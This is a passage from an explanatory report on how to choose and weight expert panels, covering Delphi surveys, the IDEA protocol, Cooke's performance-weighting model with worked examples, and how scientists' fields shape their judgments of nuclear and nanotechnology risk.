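The forecast has moved a year towards the specialists' view and the answers have converged, although nobody has learned anything new about the technique. The numbers are invented, but dropout on this scale is realistic, since the Austrian survey lost 31% of its respondents between rounds.

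Whether this is good depends on why the specialists stick to their answers. They may know something that the others don't, in which case the shift improves the forecast. They may also have more to lose by changing their minds. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a researcher who has already defended an estimate in lectures or before a company's board may find it hard to abandon, even on an anonymous form. If Tichy is right about top experts' optimism, the second round could undo part of the correction that the others were recruited to provide. An agency can guard against this by reporting the first-round answers by level of expertise next to the final figure.

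### Experts and lay people on nuclear energy

In *Is Diversity in Delphi Panelist Groups Useful?* (2011), Hussler, Muller and Rondé broadened the mix further by including lay people in a Delphi on the future of nuclear energy in France. They compared how experts and lay people answered and what happened when both took part, measuring participants' responses and the degree of consensus. They could not measure accuracy at the time because the future they asked about had not yet arrived.

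The level of agreement between experts and lay people would not show whether including lay members made the French panel more or less accurate. If the two groups end up closer together, one may have persuaded the other, or people may have moved towards the majority. Kuwahara and colleagues cite research in which group pressure played a decisive part in producing conformity in Delphis. If the groups stay apart, the panel may have preserved a disagreement that a government needs to know about.

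It is still worth asking lay people about nuclear energy, because its future depends partly on what voters and residents will accept, and they know more about that than an engineer does. Japan's forecast for nuclear waste disposal, for example, failed because a social problem held up the technology. However, people may forecast what they want to happen. Austria's organisers dealt with this by asking about feasibility, importance and desirability separately. Few innovations ranked near the top for both importance and desirability, which Tichy takes as a sign that respondents distinguished between the two.

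On questions with a factual answer, lay people have usually done worse than specialists. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Werner and Zeidler, 2026), 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households predicted the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and treatment effects. Those who made more effort or reasoned in a more structured way predicted better, but still much less accurately than the economists. The British COVID-19 survey found a similar gap. Both studies compared separate groups, so they don't show how adding a few lay members would affect an expert panel's judgments. They do suggest asking residents near a reactor whether they would accept a waste store, and leaving estimates of its cost to specialists.

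### Delphi's record and the advice on panel make-up

Laboratory studies provide better evidence about Delphi's accuracy. Aichholzer summarises a 1999 review of 27 studies by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright. In twelve comparisons, Delphi groups were more accurate than "statistical groups", in which researchers average people's answers without showing them to one another. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Against ordinary groups that met and talked, Delphi groups were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi was not consistently better than other structured methods, such as the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas alone before a moderated discussion.

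If Delphi and simple averaging were equally good, a split at least as uneven as twelve to two, excluding ties, would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The same calculation for the five-to-one split between Delphi and ordinary discussion gives 22%. The evidence that feedback improves on averaging is therefore fairly strong, but the advantage over ordinary discussion could easily be luck. Both calculations treat the studies as independent and ignore the size of each difference.

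Rowe and Wright recommend a panel of 5 to 20 experts with disparate knowledge. The error formula supports this range, since five equally accurate panellists would achieve 80% of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited number would, and 20 would achieve 95%. Aichholzer instead cites advice to have at least ten people left after dropouts, with no fixed maximum.

There is much less evidence for the recommendation to choose panellists with disparate knowledge. The studies in the review mostly compared procedures, not panels with different members, and Rowe and Wright complain that researchers often failed to control how expert the panellists were. There is a good theoretical reason to mix panellists who know different things, since their errors should be less similar, but Delphi's better results than other methods are not evidence that mixing helps. GESIS, a German social science institute,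 found hardly any explicit rules for choosing a Delphi's experts, and some confusion among the people who had to recruit them.

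## Scoring individual experts in structured elicitation

Respondents to the Austrian technology Delphi graded their own expertise, and nobody checked those grades. In structured expert elicitation, analysts can test panellists by asking them questions with known answers. Two research programmes have done this for years, but they give different advice. The ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues recommend recruiting widely and usually count every panellist equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke recommends giving most of the weight to the experts who do best on the test.

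### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, ranging from novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, everyone privately rated themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. The researchers took the correct answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases.

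The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the average rating others gave them. Agreement was strong even where most participants were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. In the table, a positive correlation with accuracy means the higher-rated experts gave better answers.

| Workshop | Rating and years of experience | Rating and accuracy before discussion | Rating and accuracy after discussion |
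|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

More experienced people received higher ratings, but the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. None of the twelve correlations between rating and accuracy is statistically significant, but the workshops were small, and with 20 people a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. Pooling all six workshops gives a correlation of about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it, both just short of significance. Reputation is therefore probably a weak sign of accuracy, accounting for 3% or 4% of the variation between people. A chapter in Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), partly by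 the same researchers, concludes that credentials typically have no correlation with performance, which is a slightly stronger claim than these results support.

In all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, the experts' average accuracy improved after they had seen and discussed each other's answers. In five workshops, the group's average was about as accurate as the member whose reputation was rated highest, or more accurate. In the other, that member did slightly better. But this comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion and that member's answers from before it.

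### Why Burgman's group recruits widely

Burgman and colleagues recommend "broadly-defined expert groups". If reputation hardly predicts accuracy, an agency gains little by inviting only eminent people and may exclude some of the best judges. Every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but no one could have identified that person from the other participants' ratings. Less eminent panellists can also contribute information during discussion, and they may make different mistakes, which would improve the average.

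Breadth here mainly means including people of different standing, such as a junior frog biologist on a panel of senior ones, which adds no new field. The workshops are evidence against choosing experts by seniority. They provide no evidence that adding an economist to a panel of molecular biologists would help, because the researchers did not compare single-field panels with mixed ones.

### The IDEA protocol step by step

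The workshops already followed most of the steps of what became the IDEA protocol. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe the protocol in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The organisers first recruit a varied group and write questions with only one possible meaning.

In the "investigate" step, each panellist studies the question and answers it alone. For a quantity, such as how many of 200 edited plants will carry an unintended cut in their DNA, the panellist gives four numbers:

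- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

Asking for the extremes first discourages people from settling on a best guess and staying too close to it. Letting panellists choose their own level of confidence, rather than asking everyone for, say, a 90% range, also reduces overconfidence. The analyst then converts the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose a panellist gives a low of 10, a high of 30 and a best guess of 18, with 60% confidence. The analyst can multiply the distances from the best guess by 90/60 to get a 90% range of 6 to 36.

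In the "discuss" step, panellists see everyone's answers and a facilitator asks them to explain the differences. One may have read an unpublished result, while another may have understood "unintended cut" differently. Panellists in a traditional Delphi cannot sort out such misunderstandings directly.

In the "estimate" step, each panellist privately gives a second answer. Colleagues may know what a panellist argued in the discussion, but they don't see the final number, so a junior member can disagree with a senior one without a confrontation. In the "aggregate" step, the analyst combines the second answers, usually with equal weights. The protocol does not require consensus, and the individual answers remain available to show how far the panel disagreed.

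### Cooke's classical model

In Cooke's method, the experts usually answer 10 to 15 test questions as well as the real ones. For each question, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

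Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, explain the two scores that the analyst calculates. The first, statistical accuracy, compares the expected shares pᵢ with the shares sᵢ that the expert achieved on N questions:

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

A chi-square test with three degrees of freedom converts D into a p-value, which is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This p-value is the expert's calibration score. A score near 1 is excellent, and analysts often give no weight to experts who score below 0.05.

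An expert could do well on this score by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ones. If the four intervals take up shares rᵢ of the span of plausible values, the score for one question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ).

The analyst averages this over the questions and multiplies it by statistical accuracy to get the expert's weight. Neither score depends directly on how close the expert's best guess is to the truth.

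### Three experts and ten questions

Suppose the agency tests three candidates for its gene-editing panel. Anna's ranges cover 60% of the plausible values, Ben's cover 30% and Carla's cover 10%. For simplicity, each range is in the middle of the plausible values. The table shows how many of the ten true values fell into each interval.

| Expert | Lowest 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Highest 5% | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
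|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 43% |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

With ten questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. For Carla,

D = 2 × [3 ln(3/0.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 3 ln(3/0.5)] ≈ 15.0,

which gives a p-value of 0.002. Six of the ten answers surprised her, although she had expected only one surprise. Her precision can't make up for that, and she falls below the cut-off of 0.05. Ben gets more weight than Anna because his ranges are much narrower and still reasonably accurate.

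Suppose three experts' answers to a real question imply probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60% that more than ten laboratories will report an accident next year. With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 30%. With Cooke's weights, it is 0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 20%, or about 16%.

A single question can change the weights a lot. If one more true value had fallen above Ben's range instead of in its upper half, his statistical accuracy would have dropped from 0.31 to 0.047. His weight would have fallen to zero, and the panel's estimate would have been Anna's 10%.

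### What the percentages mean

Most experts do badly on Cooke's test. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that only 133 of 516 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. The 516 experts came from studies on subjects as varied as volcanoes, airport safety and Asian carp in Lake Erie, but none of the 49 subjects was a newly invented technology.

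Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, averaged experts' whole probability distributions and used the median of the result as the prediction. They report that these predictions were 65% better than a simple average of the experts' best guesses when experts were weighted by performance, and 46% better when they were weighted equally.

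| Panel's prediction | Reported improvement | Error as a share of the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|
| Average of best guesses (the benchmark) | – | 100% |
| Median of the distributions, equally weighted | 46% | 68% |
| Median of the distributions, weighted by performance | 65% | 61% |

The reported percentages come from ratios. The benchmark's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted prediction, so performance weighting reduced the error by 39%, not 65%. Compared with equally weighted distributions, it reduced the error by only about 12%. Most of the improvement came from combining the experts' distributions instead of their best guesses, which an agency can do without testing the experts.

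For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of their best guesses was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can pull up an average but have little effect on a median. The plain median of the best guesses might therefore have captured some of the improvement, but Cooke and colleagues do not include it in their comparison.

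### Fat tails and agreement

Extreme guesses are common in expert panels. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten test questions, for a total of 698 experts. Cooke measured errors as a fraction of the true value, so a guess of 300 when the truth is 100 has an error of 2. These errors have a very fat tail, meaning enormous errors occur often enough to dominate the average. The average error kept jumping as Cooke included more guesses.

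The error formula for a panel's mean assumes that individual errors have a stable variance. When they don't, adding a panellist can make the average worse, because the newcomer may contribute a wildly high guess. Part of the problem is the linear scale, on which a guess a hundred times too high is off by 99 times the true value, while one a hundred times too low is off by only 0.99 times the true value. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both are off by 2.

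How the answers are combined again makes a huge difference. In the 49 studies from the 2020 paper, the average of best guesses had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 for the equally weighted distributions and 2.2 for the performance-weighted ones. Cooke concludes that better forecasts require better experts rather than bigger crowds. The average of best guesses did even worse in the 40 larger panels, with a mean error of 23,221, but a few enormous errors could account for that difference.

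Cooke also found that agreement between experts did not predict how well a panel would do. When more of a panel's best guesses fell on the same side of the true value, its members' statistical accuracy tended to be lower, but the percentage error of their average guess tended to be smaller. Neither relationship was strong. A government therefore shouldn't treat a panel as more reliable just because it is unanimous.

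The same data give a rough value for r, the correlation between panellists' errors, which an agency usually has to guess. Cooke recorded where the true value fell within each expert's distribution and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If r is 0.39, averaging ten people's judgments leaves 45% of one person's expected squared error, and adding more people cannot reduce it below 39%. The correlation was much weaker for whether experts' 90% ranges contained the true value. Testing can therefore identify overconfident panellists, but it is less useful against an error that most of the panel shares.

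### Recruiting widely and weighting narrowly

Following Burgman's advice makes a panel larger and more varied, but Cooke's weights reduce its effective size, which is commonly measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten people with equal weights have an effective size of ten. In the invented example, the three people have an effective size of 1.96 because Carla's weight is zero. In some of Cooke's studies, a single expert receives all the weight.

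Despite this contrast, both approaches reject reputation as a basis for weighting and rely on structured questions and private answers. Burgman and colleagues also support testing experts in principle. An agency could recruit widely and then weight experts heavily by test performance, and Cooke's own results support doing so. If each candidate has a 26% chance of passing the test, as in the 2019 data, a group of three has only a 59% chance of including anyone who passes, compared with 95% for a group of ten.

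Their main disagreement is about what the agency should do after the test. Equal weighting keeps the benefit of averaging many people but includes the overconfident ones. Performance weighting removes much of that overconfidence, but it uses only a handful of answers to identify it and may base the result on just one or two people, including their errors.

On a panel drawn from many fields, performance weighting can also undervalue experts whose fields the test questions don't cover. If all ten test questions are about molecular biology, an ecologist will probably get a low weight, even on a question about what an edited organism would do in a river. The agency could write test questions for each part of the problem and give each panellist a separate weight for each part, though this would require many more questions. It should also record any hazard that a low-scoring panellist points out.

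### Weighting and discussion on the same data

Hemming and colleagues applied both approaches to the same set of answers. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups had used the IDEA protocol to answer 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at a particular reef. Later monitoring established the true values. When the analysts averaged the ends of the experts' ranges, as IDEA users often do, the typical group's 90% ranges contained 77% of the true values. When they averaged whole distributions instead, the ranges contained 85%, with or without performance weights.

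Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can produce a range that no expert considers likely. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 average to 5 to 6. Averaging whole distributions, as the linear pool of COVID-19 forecasts did, avoids this.

Performance weighting helped on the reef questions by narrowing the ranges without making them less reliable. But Cooke's most selective weights made some groups' best guesses less accurate than those of the median individual. Hemming and colleagues also tested the weights on the same questions they had used to calculate them, which favours weighting. They conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to.

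Hanea and colleagues used data from the IARPA forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Their own team had 150 participants, who each answered up to 96 questions in groups of about ten. Most participants became more accurate after discussion, and those who posted more comments and shared more sources tended to have better Brier scores. But no control group answered twice without discussion, so the improvement could have come from the second try. The more active participants may also have scored better because they were more diligent.

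From the third year, the researchers grouped the previous year's best performers together without telling them. These groups did better than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant in the year the researchers report in detail. Applying Cooke's weights within the top group improved its score slightly, but again not significantly. The gain was likely to be small because the group contained few weak forecasters for the weights to remove.

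Together, the two datasets suggest that an agency should first organise a good discussion and combine the experts' whole distributions. Weighting experts by their performance may then help further, but the evidence for a large extra gain is weak.

### The dispute over validation

Researchers disagree about how to show that performance weights work. Hemming and colleagues report that performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of 78 studies when analysts scored both on the test questions used to set the performance weights. This is a poor test because some experts will have done well on those questions by luck.

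Cross-validation is fairer because the analyst calculates the weights from some of the test questions and scores the panel on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to use eight for the weights and two for scoring, and the analyst averages the results over all 45. Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis in which performance weights won in 54 of 73 studies. Cooke and colleagues report 42 wins in the 49 studies since 2006, some of which were also in that analysis. If the methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about one in five million.

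A "win" here means a higher product of statistical accuracy and information. The performance-weighted panels won because their ranges were narrower, although their statistical accuracy was lower on average (0.43 compared with 0.54). A regulator who cares more about avoiding surprises than about precision might therefore prefer equal weights.

Cross-validation also doesn't test the exact weights an agency would use, because dropping a few questions can change them completely. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions. Eight of the experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions the analyst left out.

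Critics of performance weighting, including Gene Rowe, argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each invented "expert" had a random mixture of real experts' answers. The real experts' average statistical accuracy exceeded 95% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if differences between experts were just luck.

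The result is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weighting, but this doesn't follow, because ten questions may be too few to measure the differences in skill well enough to improve on equal weights. The cross-validation results are better evidence that performance-based weights help.

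Both methods also use only test questions. Critics want evidence that performance weights predict the quantities the experts were hired to estimate, and Hanea and colleagues share that concern.

### Nuclear costs and the expert's employer

Energy technologies offer some evidence about what happens when researchers elicit estimates carefully but can't yet score them. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined three studies in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building nuclear reactors in 2030. The central estimates ranged from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt of capacity. After allowing for the type of reactor and the level of public research spending, the researchers found clear differences between groups:

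- Experts in industry expected costs about 32% higher than academics did.
- Experts in public institutions expected costs about 14% higher than academics did.
- American experts expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did.

The percentages are approximations from a logarithmic model, and an exact conversion gives 37%, 15% and 20%. In that model, a panel of European industry experts would expect the same reactor to cost about 70% more than a panel of American academics would. Doubling public research spending would change the estimate much less. The researchers report an 8% reduction, though their formula implies about 6%.

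Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, materials and licensing, and that Europeans had recently seen nuclear projects run over budget. In the Austrian Delphi, by contrast, the top experts in business were more optimistic than academics about whether innovations would succeed. Industry experts are therefore not always more optimistic, which gives an agency another reason to follow Tichy's advice and mix affiliations.

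The differences remained after discussion. Seventeen of the experts met after answering individually, but only a few changed their estimates, and only slightly. Nobody can yet say which group was right about 2030.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared elicited costs for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Simple models that extended past cost trends did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Wind power costs also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, specialists expected too much progress in hydrogen and carbon capture.

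### Test questions for a technology with no history

Cooke's method needs questions that the experts can't look up but the analyst can eventually answer. These are hard to find even in well-studied subjects. Hemming and colleagues had trouble writing questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would resolve within three to six months, even though the reef is heavily monitored. Accident counts for a new technology will usually be zero, and Hemming and colleagues also advise against questions about counts that are often zero, because the scoring method handles them badly.

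A new technology still has some measurable parts. Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining the experiment that would answer the real question, which often brings to mind similar, unpublished experiments. For the gene-editing panel, an analyst could ask how often the technique cut DNA in the wrong place in a laboratory's unpublished trials, how long regulators took over recent applications, or how many containment failures another country recorded for an older technique.

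How well such scores predict performance on the real question is uncertain. Overconfidence seems fairly consistent in a person, at least within one session, so someone whose ranges are too narrow on questions about an older technique may well make the same mistake about the new one. Knowledge transfers less easily, and Hemming and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how far a test question can be from the real one before it stops predicting performance.

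The agency could divide its question into parts and test the panellists on those that have data. To estimate the chance that an edited organism causes serious damage, the panel needs to know how often the edit goes wrong, how often organisms escape, whether they survive outside and how much harm they do. The analyst could weight the panellists' estimates of the first two by their scores on test questions. If no edited organism of this kind has ever escaped, the analyst would have no direct data for testing panellists on the last two, so equal weights would be easier to defend for those.

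## Nanotechnology and nuclear waste: how a scientist's field shapes the harm seen

Experts' estimates of nuclear costs varied with their employer and continent, and scientists' estimates of harm vary with their field. An agency that appoints a panel of respected scientists may therefore partly determine how much harm the panel sees when it chooses which university departments to recruit from.

### Nuclear waste

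In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 American scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, wanted stricter environmental rules and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

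Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government also saw more risk than business consultants and those at federal organisations or private research laboratories. These differences were statistically significant, but with 1,011 respondents even small differences can be. If half the respondents had been life scientists, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation between them and the rest would have been significant.

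*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes what appears to be the same survey. It went to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities, and about two thirds replied. On the permanent storage of nuclear waste, 25% of the scientists saw "extreme" risk or "a lot", 31% saw some, and 43% saw slight risk or none, so an agency could easily have found ten scientists on either side.

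Political ideology did not predict the scientists' answers once Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had controlled for other beliefs. Scientists who knew more about radiation, or who trusted nuclear power plant spokespersons, saw less risk. The strongest predictor was agreement that the only solution was to stop producing the waste, but that opinion is so close to a judgment of high risk that it does little to explain that judgment.

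*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, which covers members of the same association in the same two states, reports that women saw more risk than men, that life scientists saw more than physical scientists, and that the two effects add together. Neither difference accounts for the other, so the balance of men and women in each field does not explain the gap between fields.

### The makers of nanomaterials and the people who test them

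Nanomaterials contain particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). They can behave differently from the same substance in larger pieces, which makes them useful and their risks hard to predict.

In 2007 Maria Powell published interviews with 20 scientists about the risks of nanotechnology. Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues (2015) summarise the results in *Great deeds or great risks?* "Upstream" scientists, such as engineers, chemists and physicists, tended to think that nanotechnology posed no new or substantial risks. Most "downstream" scientists, such as toxicologists and epidemiologists, were concerned about its effects on health and the environment. Twenty interviews can show how scientists reason, but they are too few to show how common each view is.

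*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) tested the pattern with a 2010 survey of 404 American and Canadian experts. One group developed nanomaterials, another studied their effects on health and the environment, and the third worked for government agencies that assess or regulate them. Everyone compared the risks of nanotechnology with its benefits, then rated the risk of 14 uses and situations, such as cosmetics, fuel additives and exposure at work. The study combined the 14 ratings into an index with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It used similar indices to measure how far respondents saw the risks as new and uncertain, and how strongly they preferred precautionary regulation.

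| | Nanoscientists and engineers | Health and environment scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 180 | 121 | 103 |
| Response rate | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Don't know whether benefits outweigh risks | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Perceived risk (index) | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Risks seen as new and uncertain (index) | −0.29 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
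| Preference for precaution (index) | −0.29 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The nanoscientists saw significantly less risk than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Nanoscientists and regulators differed by 0.46 standard deviations, a modest gap when comparing individuals. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen regulator sees more risk than a randomly chosen nanoscientist about 65% of the time.

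The gap matters more for panels than for individual experts. The average rating from ten regulators would be higher than the average from ten nanoscientists about 88% of the time. A larger panel drawn from one field would reflect that field's outlook even more reliably.

The three groups largely agreed on which uses were riskier. All of them, for example, ranked computer chips made with nanomaterials at or near the bottom. An agency choosing which uses to study first would have got much the same list from any group, but it might have got different answers about whether a particular use was safe enough.

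### Novelty and precaution

Beaudrie and colleagues then tried to explain the gap. Group membership alone explained only 3.9% of the variation in perceived risk. Adding people's gender, education, year of graduation, discipline and type of employer raised this to 7.9%. Adding their views on novelty raised it to 16.9%, then their attitudes to regulation to 24.6%, and finally their ratings of ten other technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines, to 39.3%. With all these factors included, group membership had no significant effect of its own.

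People's ratings of other technologies were the best predictor of their individual answers, but those ratings can't explain the gap between the groups, because all three groups rated the other technologies about equally risky. Novelty and precaution can explain roughly three fifths of the 0.46 gap. Regulators scored 0.68 higher than nanoscientists on novelty, and each point of novelty went with a rise of 0.21 in perceived risk, so novelty accounts for about 0.14 of the gap. The same calculation for precaution also gives about 0.14.

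Beaudrie and colleagues conclude that attitudes, rather than group membership itself, drive the difference. An agency that recruits regulators also recruits their typical attitudes, so this distinction matters less when choosing a panel. If years of regulatory work teach people to see nanomaterials as new, the job affects their judgment through that attitude. The novelty score also overlaps with what it is meant to explain, because one of its items is whether nanomaterials pose risks that larger pieces of the same material do not.

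In this survey, a person's discipline is hard to separate from their job. Of the nanoscientists, 85% had a background only in the physical sciences, compared with 6% of the regulators, and none of the regulators worked at a university. Bertoldo and colleagues asked 163 European specialists about both discipline and job. Physicists and chemists mostly saw opportunities, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists saw both opportunities and risks. Environmental scientists were divided. Whether someone worked as a researcher, policy adviser, administrator or regulator made no significant difference. This suggests that discipline matters more than job, although only about ten of the respondents were regulators.

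### Knowledge, self-selection or interest

Each field may see a real part of the harm. A biologist knows how radiation damages cells, and an engineer knows how a storage container might fail. If such knowledge explains the gaps between groups, they should be widest on the questions that one group knows best. In the nanotechnology survey, the widest gap was over exposure at work, which toxicologists and regulators probably know more about. But across most of the 14 uses, the groups' ratings rose and fell together at slightly different levels, which looks more like a general difference in outlook than a difference in specialist knowledge.

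The regulators' opinion of their own agencies fits the knowledge explanation better. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2013), in *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies*, analysed answers from the 254 respondents who said they lived in the United States. All three groups doubted that federal agencies were ready to control the risks of most of the 14 uses. The 54 regulators doubted it most, scoring 0.68 standard deviations below the nanoscientists. They may know of problems that outsiders don't. They may also have a reason to stress that their agencies need more staff or stronger powers, and Beaudrie and colleagues warn that people so close to regulation may focus too narrowly on risk.

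People may also choose fields that suit their views. Someone who worries about pollution may be more likely to study ecology than nuclear engineering. This would explain why the life scientists in the nuclear waste survey saw more environmental risk of every kind. It fits the nanotechnology survey less well. If cautious people tended to become regulators, the regulators should have rated pesticides and nuclear power as riskier than the nanoscientists did, but they didn't.

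Self-interest may also affect judgment. A scientist whose grants depend on a material has a reason to believe that it is safe. Similarly, the top experts in the Austrian Delphi were the most hopeful about their own innovations. On a four-point scale, nanoscientists' agreement that nanomaterials offer new benefits averaged 3.50, while their agreement that the materials pose new risks averaged 2.89. Among regulators the two averages were almost the same. Beaudrie and colleagues interpret the nanoscientists' gap as optimism among developers, but a new property can bring a benefit without a new hazard. Self-interest could also explain why scientists' views of nuclear waste vary with their employer, but scientists choose their employers as well as their fields, and their views may have influenced that choice.

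Scientists were more worried than the public about nanotechnology's unknown effects on health and the environment, according to a 2007 report described in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*.

Researchers could separate these explanations by following students from before they specialise until well into their careers. If future toxicologists and future materials scientists already disagreed when they started university, self-selection would explain at least part of the gap. If the gap opened later, training or work must have caused it. Researchers could distinguish knowledge from interest by showing each group the other's unpublished results and checking whether their estimates converged. They could also follow toxicologists who move from a university to a manufacturer. If their opinions changed soon after the move, without new evidence,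 that would point to interest.

None of these studies would show which group was right. A study could show that only if the groups predicted something measurable, such as the result of an upcoming toxicity test.

### Has any field proved nearer the mark?

Nobody appears to have checked the 2010 ratings against later toxicology, which would be hard. The experts rated each use as posing almost no risk, slight risk, moderate risk or high risk "to society". Showing in a laboratory that a particle damages lung cells at a certain dose doesn't establish whether cosmetics or fuel additives should have been rated "slight" or "moderate".

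Nanomaterials also vary too much for a single judgment of their risk. *The Evolution of Nanoparticle Regulation* (2026), a review of research from 2015 to 2025, notes that nanoparticles differ in size, composition, coating and use, so rules based only on a substance's chemical identity or mass were often inadequate. This gives some support to those who said in 2010 that existing methods were unsuitable for nanomaterials, a view more common among regulators than nanoscientists. But they could have been right about the methods for measuring risk and still have overestimated the harm.

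Without a known outcome, the average of the fields can't be assumed to be the best estimate, because it depends on who is invited. On the index of perceived risk, a panel of five nanoscientists and five regulators would average 0.03, while one with eight nanoscientists and two regulators would average −0.11. Zero is not a neutral benchmark either, since it is only the average of the people who answered the survey. If either field was right, every member added from the other would have made the panel's estimate worse. A mixed panel avoids relying entirely on the more biased field, but both fields may be wrong in the same direction, as all four professions were about AI's progress in mathematics.

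A dispute about radiation shows the difference between averaging opinions and weighing evidence. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) describes three models of how low doses affect cancer risk. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level are unlikely to do harm. In the linear model, risk rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero. In the supralinear model, small doses do disproportionately great harm. Many supporters of nuclear programmes thought the linear model overestimated the risk, while critics thought it underestimated it. The choice of safety standard could change government spending by more than a trillion dollars.

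In 1997 the US Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the question. Critics of nuclear power objected that the committee's nominees favoured looser standards and had not disclosed conflicts of interest, and the Academy made modest changes to the membership. In 2005 the committee concluded that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger. This model lies between the other two, but the committee chose it after reviewing the available studies. If those studies had pointed to a threshold, a compromise between the two camps would have been wrong. Because the committee's membership was disputed, its conclusion can't fully settle which camp was right.

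Barke and colleagues distinguish a scientist's beliefs about radiation from the model they would use to set a safety standard. A scientist may think a threshold is likely and still want standards based on the linear model, in case there is no threshold. Values affect the choice of model, and they may also affect the beliefs about radiation. Slovic (1999) argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews influence scientists' judgments of risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise.

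The life scientists' stronger objection to imposing risks without consent is a value, so no experiment could show it to be mistaken. If an agency asks its gene-editing panel only "how risky is this?", the answer will mix such values with beliefs about biology. The agency could ask separately how much risk is acceptable, and publish the answers to each question by field.

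## Horizon scans in conservation, bioengineering and health technology

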